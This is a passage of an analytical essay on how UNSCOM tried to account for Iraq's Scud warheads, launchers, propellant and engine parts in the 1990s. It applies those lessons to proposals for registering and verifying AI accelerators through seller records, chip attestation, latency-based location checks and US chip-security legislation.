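| Fired in the Gulf War | 88 | 87 | 87 |
| Destroyed under supervision | 36 | 39 | 37 |
| Secretly destroyed | 119 | 118 | 120 |
| Total | 819 | 819 | 819 |

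The three versions give the same total, but every line differs. Whoever drew them up knew the total had to be 819, so if they removed a warhead from one line, they had to add it to another.

The largest disagreement is over the warheads destroyed under supervision. This should have been the most certain line, because inspectors saw the warheads destroyed, but they did not always record where each one had come from. When UNSCOM destroyed special warheads at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons site, in 1992 and 1993, nobody noted which ones were imported, and the two sides had to work it out later. Iraq's delegation gave a similar example from 1991, in which UNSCOM listed four warheads of another type as three imported and one Iraqi-made, then found that one was imported and three were Iraqi-made.

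The Iraq Survey Group judged the December 1997 document to be the factual account but could not verify it. Iraq went back to the 1996 figures in its December 2002 declaration.

The excavations provided stronger evidence that an account can add up and still be wrong. Iraq's account in early 1998 explained all 819 imported warheads and left none at Project 144/2, which built Iraq's own warheads. But the crews dug up remnants of about ten imported warheads in areas connected with the project, and none of them seemed to be in Iraq's records of the secret destruction. Iraq replied that it might have destroyed six to eight of them without recording it, and that this would not change the final balance. The balance could stay the same only if other entries were wrong, and some were. A few of the warheads Iraq had listed as imported turned out to be Iraqi-made.

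### Warheads that Iraq used up twice

UNSCOM also found about 25 imported warheads that Iraq's documents listed twice as used or destroyed. Each repeated serial number might hide another warhead that had no entry. A disproportionate number of the repeated entries were for special warheads, which worried the experts most.

Iraq said some warhead serial numbers appeared twice because shipping containers had been reused. According to Amer Rashid, workers had put some Iraqi-made chemical warheads into empty containers that still carried the serial numbers of imported warheads. Iraq had painted all its special warheads alike, so the army could not tell them apart and copied down the number on the container. If the imported warhead with that number had been fired at Iran years before, the number would now appear twice.

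There was some evidence for this. Iraq pointed out that even among the imported warheads UNSCOM destroyed, five had numbers that did not match their containers. But Iraq itself thought the explanation might apply to only two to five chemical warheads. Army officers who had managed the stock also said they kept their inventory from the papers accompanying each warhead, not by looking at the containers, and the papers for imported and Iraqi-made warheads were very different. The experts concluded that Iraq had not explained all the known cases.

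The markings on the warheads were no more reliable. Iraq had to admit at the meeting that its earlier statements about how it marked chemical warheads were completely wrong. UNSCOM had to provide the evidence that "A" stood for one chemical filling and "A+B" for another. The experts found it difficult to understand how anybody could make such mistakes with weapons this dangerous. Iraq may have misremembered, since it was relying largely on its staff's memories, but whatever the reason, UNSCOM couldn't use the letters to sort the remnants.

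### The planted nose cones at Nibai

Iraq said it had blown up 45 special warheads in July 1991 in two pits at Nibai, an empty area without landmarks. In April 1992 it showed an UNSCOM team 43 nose cones there, and the team accepted them as evidence that the special warheads were gone.

More than five years later, in August 1997, excavators found a few pieces of special warheads about a kilometre away, at a spot UNSCOM called P3. Iraq had not declared destroying any special warheads there. It said a farmer had dug up the pieces at the original site, carried them to P3 and buried them again. UNSCOM repeated this account in a briefing text that appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Missile-Related Issues* (2008), and added that the farmer would have had to bury the pieces two metres deep.

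By February 1998 the excavators had recovered at least eight special warheads from P3. The experts thought the amount and layout of the debris suggested a separate destruction site. If the 43 nose cones of 1992 had also come from special warheads, the total was at least 51, but Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 45. Either Iraq had made more special warheads than it admitted, or some of the nose cones in the original pits had not come from special warheads.

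At the Baghdad meeting Iraq chose the second explanation, saying there had probably been "a movement of conventional warhead remnants" into the special warhead pits before the inspectors came, for a reason that was no longer clear. Amer Rashid added that the 1992 team had looked only at the nose cones and had not considered the mass of lead inside them, which the experts did consider in 1997 and 1998. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies text, Iraq had admitted by June 1998 that it had tampered with the evidence by planting conventional remnants at the sites.

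Interviews had not exposed the deception, because all the Iraqis who had taken part in the destruction at Nibai told UNSCOM that they had destroyed every special warhead in the two declared pits. An Iraqi document also turned out to be unreliable. According to UNSCOM's June briefing (1998), it supported the claim that 15 special warheads arrived at Nibai late on 8 July 1991 and were destroyed the next day. But an aerial photograph taken on 9 July showed no warheads and no destruction, according to another part of the briefing kept by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008).

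Even after conceding that P3 was a separate site, Iraq gave inconsistent accounts of what it had destroyed there. In February it suggested that it had destroyed up to 13 chemical warheads, and in March it declared ten. When the two sides met that month, UNSCOM's experts still had questions about the timing and method of the destruction (United Nations, 1998). By June the experts had found 15 special warheads at P3, which they thought were most probably biological.

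Iraq's confession was embarrassing, but that is not enough reason to believe it, because Iraq also benefited from saying the earlier evidence was false. Otherwise it would have had to explain a surplus of special warheads. But the completed excavations support the confession. If the original pits had held 43 real special warheads and P3 another 15, the crews should have found about 58. They found between 43 and 45 across all the sites, close to the 45 Iraq declared.

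UNSCOM still did not consider the special warheads fully accounted for, partly because of a dispute over traces of the nerve agent VX, which concerned the warheads' contents rather than their number. It also concluded from the physical evidence that Iraq had kept some of the 15 biological warheads it claimed to have destroyed all at once beyond July 1991. UNSCOM had therefore found nearly the right number of special warheads but could not confirm when Iraq had destroyed them.

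The trick at Nibai could work against any inspector who counts remnants by type. Iraq only had to move the wreckage of conventional warheads from one pit to another to use it as evidence for two claims, without destroying any extra warheads. Inspectors can detect this if they count all the types at all the sites together, because every nose cone added to one pit is missing from another. They also need a feature that distinguishes the types, such as the lead in the nose cones. UNSCOM had better protection with engines, because a serial number tied each engine to one missile even if someone moved it.

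### The fifty that nobody found

UNSCOM never found remnants of some 50 conventional warheads that Iraq said it had secretly destroyed. Its final report counted about 25 of these as imported and 25 as Iraqi-made. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a section of the Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes an earlier UNSCOM assessment, from 1998, that some 30 of the 50 were Iraqi-made.

In February 1998 Iraq suggested that more wreckage might still lie underground and urged UNSCOM to bring in advanced survey equipment. Later digging at the declared sites gave this little support. The number of imported conventional warheads UNSCOM was missing fell only from 25 in February to 24 when the excavations ended. Iraq might have forgotten a pit, as it claimed to have forgotten P3, but UNSCOM complained that Iraq had never given a definite explanation for the missing remnants.

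Confusion between imported and Iraqi-made warheads does not explain the shortage either. If Iraq had recorded ten of its own warheads as imported, inspectors would have found ten too few imported warheads and ten too many Iraqi ones, but they were short of both. Some nose cones may have been too badly damaged to identify, and local people may have carried off others as scrap, as Iraq said had happened to metal at some of the destruction sites. Nobody has shown that either explanation accounts for 50 warheads.

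UNSCOM's best evidence that Iraq might have kept some warheads came from Taji, where Iraq said it had hidden 30 conventional warheads in five pits. Iraq claimed to have dug up and destroyed them all by 17 July 1991. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, aerial photographs showed that digging continued after 12 August and that somebody had removed objects from the site. Iraq destroyed some of its weapons that October, so the objects may have been warheads that it blew up later than it admitted. The photographs are therefore stronger evidence that Iraq's dates were false than that any warheads survived.

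In 2003 UNMOVIC thought that Iraq might have kept the missing warheads and undocumented propellant for a hidden missile force. This inference is fairly weak for the warheads, because Iraq had had many more warheads than missiles. On 3 March 2003 Iraq offered a recount and new joint excavations, and named eight people who it said had transported and destroyed the warheads. Three days later UNMOVIC was still reviewing the offer and did not know whether it would help.

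## Launchers, propellant and home-built missile parts

Iraq had so many spare warheads that a missing one was weak evidence of a hidden missile. Launchers and propellant were more useful evidence, because Iraq couldn't fire a missile without them and had little reason to keep them if its missiles were gone. UNSCOM drew up accounts of both. It also tried to account for the parts Iraq had been using to build its own missiles, but this was much harder.

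### Ten launchers and ten trailers

A mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries a missile, raises it upright and fires it. Iraq declared that it had 14 for combat in the Gulf War, ten imported and four home-built, called Al Nida. The supplier confirmed the number of imported launchers, according to UNSCOM's final report, which ambassadors Türk and van Walsum asked the Security Council to circulate in *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999).

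UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of five of the ten launchers in 1991, and Iraq said it had secretly destroyed the other five. In August 1997 inspectors identified the remains of all ten chassis with their launching arms. They couldn't find all the smaller equipment, but because there were ten wrecks for ten launchers, Iraq could not have counted one wreck twice. UNSCOM reported no serial numbers for the launchers, but it hardly needed them to count so few objects of this size.

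No foreign seller could say how many launchers Iraq had built itself. But each Al Nida launcher needed a 50-tonne flatbed trailer, and the company that sold Iraq these trailers confirmed it had delivered ten. Iraq had turned six into launchers, two of which were never operational, and had four left over. Counting the trailers therefore limited how many Al Nidas Iraq could have hidden. UNSCOM let Iraq keep the trailers for civilian use and saw three of the four spare ones. In November 1997 Iraq said the fourth had been stolen, and UNMOVIC was still asking for it in 2003.

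This limit applied only to launchers built on that trailer. The Washington Institute, an American research group on the Middle East, reports that Hussein Kamel advised UNSCOM after his defection not to waste time looking for mobile launchers, because Iraq could easily produce them at any time. If he was right, a complete count of the existing launchers could account for what Iraq had in 1991 but could not rule out that it built more later.

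### The crosses at Bismayah

From March 1992 Iraq maintained that it had destroyed its hidden launchers in the summer of 1991, some of them at Bismayah in July. Iraq took inspectors to the area, and they marked the spots with crosses visible from the air. UNSCOM then checked the same spots in aerial photographs from the time of the supposed destruction and found no sign of it.

UNSCOM confronted Iraq with this finding in July 1997, just after Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, succeeded Ekéus as its chairman. The next month Iraq moved the date to October 1991. UNSCOM reported in October 1997 that the new date applied to four launchers, but in its final report it gave the number as five.

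The wrong date was probably not an honest mistake. Butler (1998), in *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council*, said that Iraq had coached its witnesses for six years to support the false story, which officials who were only confused would have had no reason to do. An honest mistake is still possible, because witnesses can confuse dates and the Iraq Survey Group later found signs that Iraq had assembled its account of the destroyed missiles from eyewitness interviews.

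According to an October 1997 United Nations report, UNSCOM conceded that the new date did not change the number of destroyed launchers. It still wanted to know why Iraq had kept launchers for three months after most of its missiles were supposedly gone. At least three missiles had also survived the summer, so Iraq may have been keeping a small working force. If so, inspectors needed to know how many missiles it had and whether Iraq had destroyed them all in October.

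The dates also fit badly with Iraq's claim that it destroyed its entire stock of propellant in August and September. The launchers and missiles that it kept until October would then have been useless for their last few weeks, unless Iraq had kept some propellant longer than it admitted. In September 1997 UNSCOM asked what military purpose the hidden equipment had served. Tariq Aziz ordered the Iraqi experts, in front of Butler, not to discuss it.

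UNSCOM nevertheless treated the launcher count as settled. In April 1998, the United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) listed the accounting for imported missiles and their launchers as a particularly important result. It described UNSCOM's remaining work on Iraq's operational equipment as concerning warheads and propellant.

### Five hundred tonnes of propellant

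Iraq's Scuds burned kerosene fuel with an oxidizer called red fuming nitric acid, according to NTI, an American organisation that studies weapons of mass destruction. A liquid has no serial number, and once two deliveries are in the same tank nobody can tell them apart. Inspectors can measure how much is left, but if the owner has burned it or poured it away, they will not find remnants to count. UNSCOM's balance was as follows:

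| Tonnes | Main fuel | Oxidizer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 818 | 2,895 | Iraq's declaration, without documents |
| Used in launches and engine tests | 661 | 2,436 | Calculated from what the missiles needed; Iraqi documents for most launches and tests |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 20 | 52 | Inspectors present |
| Declared as secretly destroyed, August–September 1991 | 137 | 407 | None |

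Both columns add up, but Iraq could have calculated the last line by subtraction, and UNSCOM had only Iraq's word for those 544 tonnes. Iraq had bought about a tonne of fuel and three and a half tonnes of oxidizer per missile. At that rate, 544 tonnes was enough for more than a hundred Scuds, though for fewer of the longer Al Husseins. If Iraq had kept 5 per cent of it, it could have fuelled about six Scuds.

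Inspectors could have suspected from the supervised destruction in 1991 that Iraq was holding something back. The 48 missiles that Iraq handed over that July would have needed about 48 tonnes of fuel and 170 tonnes of oxidizer, but Iraq presented only 20 tonnes of fuel and 52 tonnes of oxidizer. Iraq might have lost some propellant in the war, but the amount it declared did not match its declared missiles.

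The figures for propellant use are also less certain than they look, because nobody measured how much went into each missile. Iraq said that in 1990 it had collected over 150 tonnes of oxidizer left in storage tanks after fuelling, and had tried with little success to make it usable again. UNSCOM did not explain whether its calculation counted this oxidizer as used. If it did, Iraq had over 150 tonnes more in 1991 than the table shows.

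### Propellant as a check on hidden missiles

Iraq never claimed to have kept any of the missing propellant for civilian industry or permitted missiles, so UNSCOM argued that Iraq's only reason to keep it would be to fire banned ones. Conversely, if Iraq could prove that all its propellant was gone, any Scud it had hidden would be useless until Iraq obtained more, and the two missing missiles would matter much less.

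This check could not detect a hidden missile that Iraq had recorded as fired, because the calculation also counted that missile's propellant as used. It was better suited to the 85 secretly destroyed missiles, because their propellant should still have been in Iraq's stock in 1991.

UNSCOM knew of two Iraqi inventory diaries covering the period of the destruction and asked for them. In June 1998 Aziz replied that propellant was not essential to disarmament and refused to include it in the programme of work (Butler, *Letter dated 16 June 1998 from the Executive Chairman*, 1998). UNSCOM complained about the refusal in its October report and said that with the documents "verification could be achieved immediately" (United Nations, *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission*, 1998). This was optimistic, because a diary could have shown what Iraq wrote down in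 1991, but inspectors would still have had to decide whether to believe it. Iraq had already changed its story, saying first that the propellant tanks at the destruction site had been empty and later that nearly half of them had been full.

Iraq also argued in June 1998 that the question no longer mattered, because the fuel lasted only seven years and the oxidizer ten. Its last Scuds had arrived by 1988, so both would have expired or nearly so. UNMOVIC investigated and concluded that the propellant would still be usable. In January 2003 it asked for the two diaries again, and Iraq said it did not have them.

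Even if inspectors had accounted for all the imported propellant, Iraq could have had other sources. It had bought about 410 tonnes of chemicals to mix its own main fuel, half the amount it had imported ready-made, and said it had secretly disposed of them all. It had also begun building a propellant factory and continued the work after the ceasefire, though it said it never finished.

After the 2003 invasion, former officials told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had hidden its ability to make nitric-acid oxidizer at the Al Qa'qa'a plant since 1991. One official said Hussein Kamel had ordered them not to declare it, and that they had obeyed even after his death. Others said Iraq feared the UN would destroy the plant, on which much of its munitions industry depended. That fear had nothing to do with Scuds, but the hidden capacity meant inspectors could not use the oxidizer balance to rule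 out a new supply.

### Project 1728

UNSCOM had the most trouble with the missiles Iraq was trying to build. Project 1728 was the programme to copy the Scud engine, which Iraq described for years as research into welding and other techniques for making agricultural pumps. Early in 1988 Iraq told its missile factories to plan for 1,000 missiles, but it maintained that it had not produced a usable one by January 1991.

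Inspectors could at least find the machines, and identified more than a hundred. In July 1995 they supervised the destruction of five: two that formed combustion chambers, two furnaces and one that balanced parts of turbo pumps. UNSCOM banned another eleven from missile work and released the rest, since Iraq had plenty of similar machines elsewhere. Iraq finally admitted the project's purpose that November.

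Working out what the machines had made was much harder. Iraq declared some 80 combustion chambers, and no foreign supplier could confirm the number. Iraq said that four had flown, 12 had been tested on a stand, seven to ten had passed inspection but remained unused, and the other 54 to 57 were rejects. According to Türk and van Walsum, Iraq conceded that it had estimated the number of rejects from the production it had expected. More than half of the total that UNSCOM was trying to account for was therefore an estimate.

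### Thirty-five turbo pumps

The turbo pumps ought to have been easier. Iraq said it couldn't make them, so it had ordered 305 from a foreign company, and the company gave UNSCOM its figures for what it had delivered. UNSCOM thus had an independent starting total, as it did for the imported Scuds. Iraq accounted for 35 pumps:

| What Iraq said became of the pumps | Number |
|---|---|
| Used in test flights, 1990 | 4 |
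| Used in engine tests on a stand, 1989–91, then melted | 10 |
| Blown up and buried in July 1991, then dug up and melted in 1992 | 9 |
| Melted in July 1991 | 11 |
| Used up in a test by the manufacturer and never delivered | 1 |
| Total | 35 |

The last entry was wrong, because documents showed that all 35 had reached Iraq. Iraq's own inventory also listed eight pumps blown up in July 1991, not nine.

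The tests were a more serious problem. UNMOVIC recorded that two of the pumps had arrived six months after the date Iraq gave for testing them. If that date was right, the tests must have used other pumps, possibly from Soviet engines, and two imported pumps that Iraq had written off would still have been unused. UNSCOM had also suspected Iraq of stripping some of the Scuds before blowing them up, and any pumps saved that way would have been in addition to the 35.

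Iraq said that at least 30 of the pumps, including the ten from the engine tests, had been sent to a foundry. UNSCOM examined the metal that Iraq said came from these pumps and found evidence of three. It couldn't tell without laboratory work whether those three were from the foreign order. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, describes some 21 pumps as unaccounted for, the number left after subtracting the 14 that Iraq said it had tested.

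The supplier's figures were therefore not enough to account for the pumps. UNSCOM could compare the Soviet list of imported missiles with engines from the pits, because an explosion had left numbered pieces. Melting leaves the same amount of metal but destroys each part's shape and number, so inspectors had a reliable total for the pumps but almost nothing to compare it with.

### From counting parts to weighing scrap

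Iraq generally melted damaged parts, blew up and buried usable ones, and threw gyroscope components into rivers and canals. Butler told the Security Council that Iraq had admitted choosing these methods to hide what it had bought or made and how far the programme had got.

UNSCOM first tried to count the parts. The main site was Al Alam, near Tikrit, where Iraq said it had destroyed nine truckloads of engine components and tools. Inspectors excavated the site in September 1997 and found only 10 to 15 per cent of the major engine components they were looking for. Everything they recovered fitted on one 12-ton vehicle.

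On 24 September, after the team had left, Iraq offered a new explanation. It said it had secretly dug up most of the components in April and May 1992 and melted them to hide from UNSCOM how much progress it had made on engines. According to Butler, Iraq said it had removed all the "assembled" components and shown inspectors the rest that May. The assembled components would have been the easiest to identify and count.

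UNSCOM then tried to account for the melted parts by weight. If Iraq had melted everything it claimed, the metal should still exist, even if the parts were no longer recognisable. Iraq said it had melted 77 tonnes and presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes, but the same foundries had been melting other scrap at the time, and only 24 of the ingots showed evidence of engine parts. If the ingots were all about the same size, those 24 weighed about 23 tonnes, less than a third of what UNSCOM was looking for.

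When inspectors told Iraq during this search that there was too little metal, Iraq said it had dumped the missing items in rivers. UNSCOM searched the rivers in July 1998 and recovered 300 to 400 kilograms of the two tonnes Iraq had declared.

Weighing also treated a tonne of production tools and a tonne of turbo pumps as equal, so a one-tonne shortage might have been unimportant or might have included the parts for several engines. The starting weight was unreliable too. In June 1998 Butler told the Security Council that inspectors had accounted for 12 of an estimated 100 tonnes at Al Alam. UNSCOM's final report, using information that Iraq provided that July, put the declared amount at 35 tonnes and the amount recovered under supervision at 11. The share that UNSCOM had found rose from an eighth to nearly a third, although it had not found any more metal.

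### What Iraq could have built

Neither counting nor weighing worked, so UNSCOM tried to work out how many engines Iraq could have made. International experts met in Baghdad in July 1998 and concluded that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a limited number of Scud-type engines but still had production problems. They also found that Iraq could not make gyroscopes, or even assemble them from foreign parts. UNSCOM had given up on a balance for gyroscope parts because Iraq's lists were incomplete and much of the evidence was in rivers.

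The experts' assessment did not say how many engines Iraq could have built, but the number of turbo pumps suggests a limit. Unless Iraq had other pumps, it could have built no more than 35 engines, or 21 after the tests it declared. If Iraq told the truth about how many chambers had passed inspection, the chambers would have lowered the limit to about ten. Only the pump limit was supported by a supplier's figures. A complete missile would also have needed imported gyroscopes, and Iraq kept more than a dozen of these until 1995.

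Butler reported in June 1998 that Iraq argued that because it had never fully mastered engines or gyroscopes, it did not need to account for all the parts. UNSCOM disagreed, and had the better case, because a country that can't make every part of an engine can still combine the parts it makes with parts it buys, as Iraq had done for its four test flights in 1990.

### Seven missiles that left no wreckage

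Iraq said that the seven home-built missiles in its inventory of the secret destruction were training missiles, or only engines, and that it had blown them up with the 85 imported ones. UNSCOM recovered thousands of pieces of imported missiles from the destruction sites but no parts of the seven. Iraq then said it had secretly removed the remains of the seven from the debris.

This explanation is plausible, because in the spring of 1992 Iraq was still hiding that it had built any engines, and an Iraqi engine in a pit would have revealed that it had. But inspectors would also have found nothing if Iraq had kept the missiles. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Iraq's declaration that it had melted all the untested combustion chambers between August and October 1991, which leaves none for seven engines that it blew up in July.

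UNSCOM worried that the seven might have been real weapons. Iraq said it had produced the training engines in April 1990, and in the same month it set up a new missile brigade, Unit 223. An Iraqi document from that April assigned several organisations to supply the brigade with missiles and launchers. When UNSCOM asked for the details in November 1998, Iraq handed over about 64 pages on personnel and items such as radios and cars.

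A new brigade would need training equipment, so the timing fits Iraq's story too. Training missiles also seem more likely because the experts thought Iraq still had production problems at the end of 1990, so it is hard to believe that the army already had seven dependable home-built missiles in April.

Laboratory analysis might have settled the question. Iraq said it had found fragments of home-built engines on 4 August 1997, but it refused to give them to UNSCOM because UNSCOM wanted to analyse them abroad. The refusal is odd because Iraq had let about 130 engines leave for foreign laboratories only five months earlier. In February 2003 Iraq offered the fragments to UNMOVIC, which was still asking to see them on 6 March, two weeks before the invasion.

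## A starting inventory for AI accelerators

Governments that restrict chip exports need to know who holds AI accelerators and how many. A chip sold to a data centre in Malaysia may have moved to China, and the seller may never find out. Researchers who want states to agree on limits to AI development need the same information. Developers train the largest AI models on many thousands of accelerators at once, so a state with enough hidden accelerators could break such an agreement unnoticed.

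The proposals for counting chips do not seem to have used Iraq's Scuds as a model. The nearest precedent is nuclear arms control. *Ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, which proposes an international register, cites Baker's analysis of how inspectors could adapt nuclear verification methods to count AI chips. The comparison with the Scuds is therefore untested, but it suggests a first step. UNSCOM could trust the total of 819 because the seller had its own list of serial numbers, so a chip inventory could start by establishing whether anyone other than the owner has such a list.

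### What the proposed registers would record

The most demanding proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Each state would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find its large clusters of AI chips, inventory them and bring them together in declared facilities. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the equipment connecting them. States would have to announce any transfer, even a domestic one, at least 14 days ahead. The treaty would also bar them from destroying chips without oversight, the way Iraq destroyed its missiles in 1991.

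*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would start from sales. Each of the most advanced chips would have a unique identifier, and producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a registry. Under the *Ohgood* proposal, an international non-profit body would keep a register of chips and their owners.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed to the US House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Department record the location and current end-user of exported AI chips. The department could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips to supply this information.

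An inventory that relied only on owners' declarations would have the same weakness as Iraq's disclosures, because an owner who left out a thousand chips could still submit a consistent account. Reports from sellers would give inspectors a second figure to compare with the owner's. A treaty would work better if it used both, as UNSCOM did when it checked Iraq's papers against the Soviet list.

None of these registers would show what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses separate registers of chip use, in which data centres would log the jobs they run. It warns that an operator could split one large job to look like several small ones. Counting the chips avoids this problem, but it gives only an upper limit on how much computing a state could do.

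### From wafer to data centre

An accelerator starts as part of a silicon wafer. Most AI chip companies, including Nvidia, design their chips and pay a foundry to make them. The main foundry is Taiwan's TSMC, which made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Workers cut the finished wafer into pieces called dies, and a packaging plant joins one or more dies with memory to make a packaged chip. The chip goes onto a board, and a server maker installs several boards, often eight, in one machine.

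| Stage | Firms involved | Usual identifier | How the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer and die | Very few foundries | Lot and wafer numbers | The customer is a front company |
| Packaged chip | A handful of large designers and their packaging plants | An identifier in the silicon, and a secret key in newer chips | Rejected chips leave the plant unrecorded |
| Board | Designers and contract manufacturers | Serial number on a label, also readable by software | Somebody changes the label or moves the chip |
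| Server | Dozens of server makers | Serial number on the case | Somebody removes the boards |
| Data centre | Thousands of buyers | The owner's own inventory | Resale, smuggling or a false declaration |

The records are easiest to collect at the top of the table, where there are few firms. Further down, chips pass through many companies in many countries, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes. Each company knows its own suppliers and customers but may not know where a chip went after the next sale.

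Inspectors could still draw up a material balance for each company. A distributor that received 1,000 accelerators should be able to show that it sold, returned or still has each one. If it claims to have sold 200 of them to a firm that has since closed, inspectors at least know which 200 to look for.

Even the first buyer in the records may be acting for someone else. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, TSMC would have known how many chips it had made for these customers but not that they were for Huawei, and an inspector using its records could have counted the chips correctly but attributed them to the wrong owner.

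Leasing causes a different problem, because the user changes but the chip doesn't move. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres until the Commerce Department issued a rule against it on 16 November 2026. Even an accurate inventory would have listed those chips as outside China.

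### The maker's records and the chip's key

The closest equivalent to the Soviet delivery list is the chip designer's record of what it made and sold. Nvidia's chips carry the identifiers such a list would need. Nvidia's standard management software, nvidia-smi, reports the serial number printed on the board and a separate processor identifier that is not on any label.

Newer chips can also prove their identity by attestation. The chip contains a secret key that never leaves it, and the maker can recognise signatures made with that key. A verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the verifier checks the signature. The number is different each time, so an old reply can't be reused. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, uses attestation for its Blackwell and Vera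 Rubin chips but not for the older Hopper generation.

This is better identification than UNSCOM had. Anyone who knew a Scud's serial number could stamp it on another engine or write it in a diary, but knowing a chip's identifier isn't enough to produce its signature. Software would also avoid copying mistakes like the one that apparently turned missile 841347 into 831347 on Iraq's list.

The sales records are weaker. The Soviet Union sold its missiles straight to the government that UNSCOM was inspecting, whereas Nvidia's first customer may be a server maker or a distributor. Nvidia may know that a chip is genuine and which company first bought it, but not who has it now. To follow the chip further, inspectors would need the records of every later seller.

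The Scud case also differs in that the seller's country was not under inspection. Under an agreement between the United States and China, American companies would supply the list and own many of the chips on it, so China could reasonably suspect them of leaving some out. TSMC's production records would be a useful check because TSMC neither designs the chips nor usually owns them, though China might not trust a Taiwanese company either.

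### Counting chips, boards or servers

UNSCOM used the engine as its counting unit for the secretly destroyed missiles. For accelerators there are three candidates:

| | Swapping it | Changing its label | Repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged chip | Requires equipment to remove it from the board | Possible on the outside, but this does not change the key inside | Owners normally replace a faulty chip |
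| Board | Quick for a technician | Easy | A workshop can mount a different chip on it |
| Server | Easy to move whole | Easy | Technicians routinely replace the boards inside |

The packaged chip is the best unit to count. Suppose an owner declares a server with eight accelerators, then sells two of them and puts two broken boards in the empty slots. An inspector would still count one server and eight boards, but would get only six responses when querying the chips for their identifiers.

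Stripped parts would also be less of a problem for chip inspectors than they were for UNSCOM, which had to consider that Iraq might have removed the turbo pumps from engines. In most data-centre accelerators, the scarce high-speed memory is in the same package as the processor, so an owner would find it hard to remove the memory and leave a working chip behind.

Boards are still useful for routine visits because inspectors can read their labels without switching anything on. A register should therefore record which chip is on which board and in which server. If a repair changes the pairing, the owner should report it, just as Iraq needed to explain why engine 878426 was not in the missile recorded in its engineer's diary.

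The register also has to define what counts as one chip. A Blackwell data-centre accelerator contains two large dies in one package, so a foundry that counts dies will report twice as many as a seller that counts packages. Inspectors who didn't notice the difference might think half the chips were missing.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Attestation identifies a chip but does not locate it. To locate it, a trusted server at a known place can measure how long the chip takes to reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres, which is too close to be in mainland China. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

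The technique depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone could extract it, a computer in Singapore could answer on behalf of a chip in Shanghai. The chip also has to be running. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, when a smuggler has a good chance to divert them. Video inspections could fill part of the gap, but Avellar warns that an owner could stage them or fake the footage with AI.

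CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the costs and benefits and recommended timed replies supplemented by a few physical inspections. This seems sensible, since inspectors could use the replies to identify chips that had stopped responding, and the visits to find out whether those chips had been smuggled or were switched off, broken or in storage.

Critics object that the checks could make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location functions would open new ways to attack the systems that use the chips. Software that can only report a chip's identity and timing is less dangerous than software that can also switch the chip off. But any added software can have flaws, and the owners of these chips are attractive targets.

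In 2025 Reuters reported, citing two sources, that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips for security reasons. But Google controls its data centres, so it does not have to worry much about an owner trying to deceive it.

### American rules at the end of 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department would need ten more staff and $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The estimate covers the department's work on rules, licences and reports, but not what chip companies would spend on tracking.

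The text Huizenga offered in June would give the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism could be a timed reply to a trusted server, a periodic inspection, or a statement by a US-based company that all its chips are accounted for. The statement would be the weakest evidence of the three, although the department would first have to establish that the company securely controlled the chips. The text does not direct the department to require hardware changes or a remote off switch.

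Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, plans to propose a stricter system in 2027, under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before going online. Owners would then have to keep their chips on the register to use them.

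The semiconductor industry had argued in March that the act's requirements were untested and might not be feasible. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

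Nvidia's later conduct also weakens the industry's argument. It introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres. By November 2026 it was requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power on its chips) outside the United States would have to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery.

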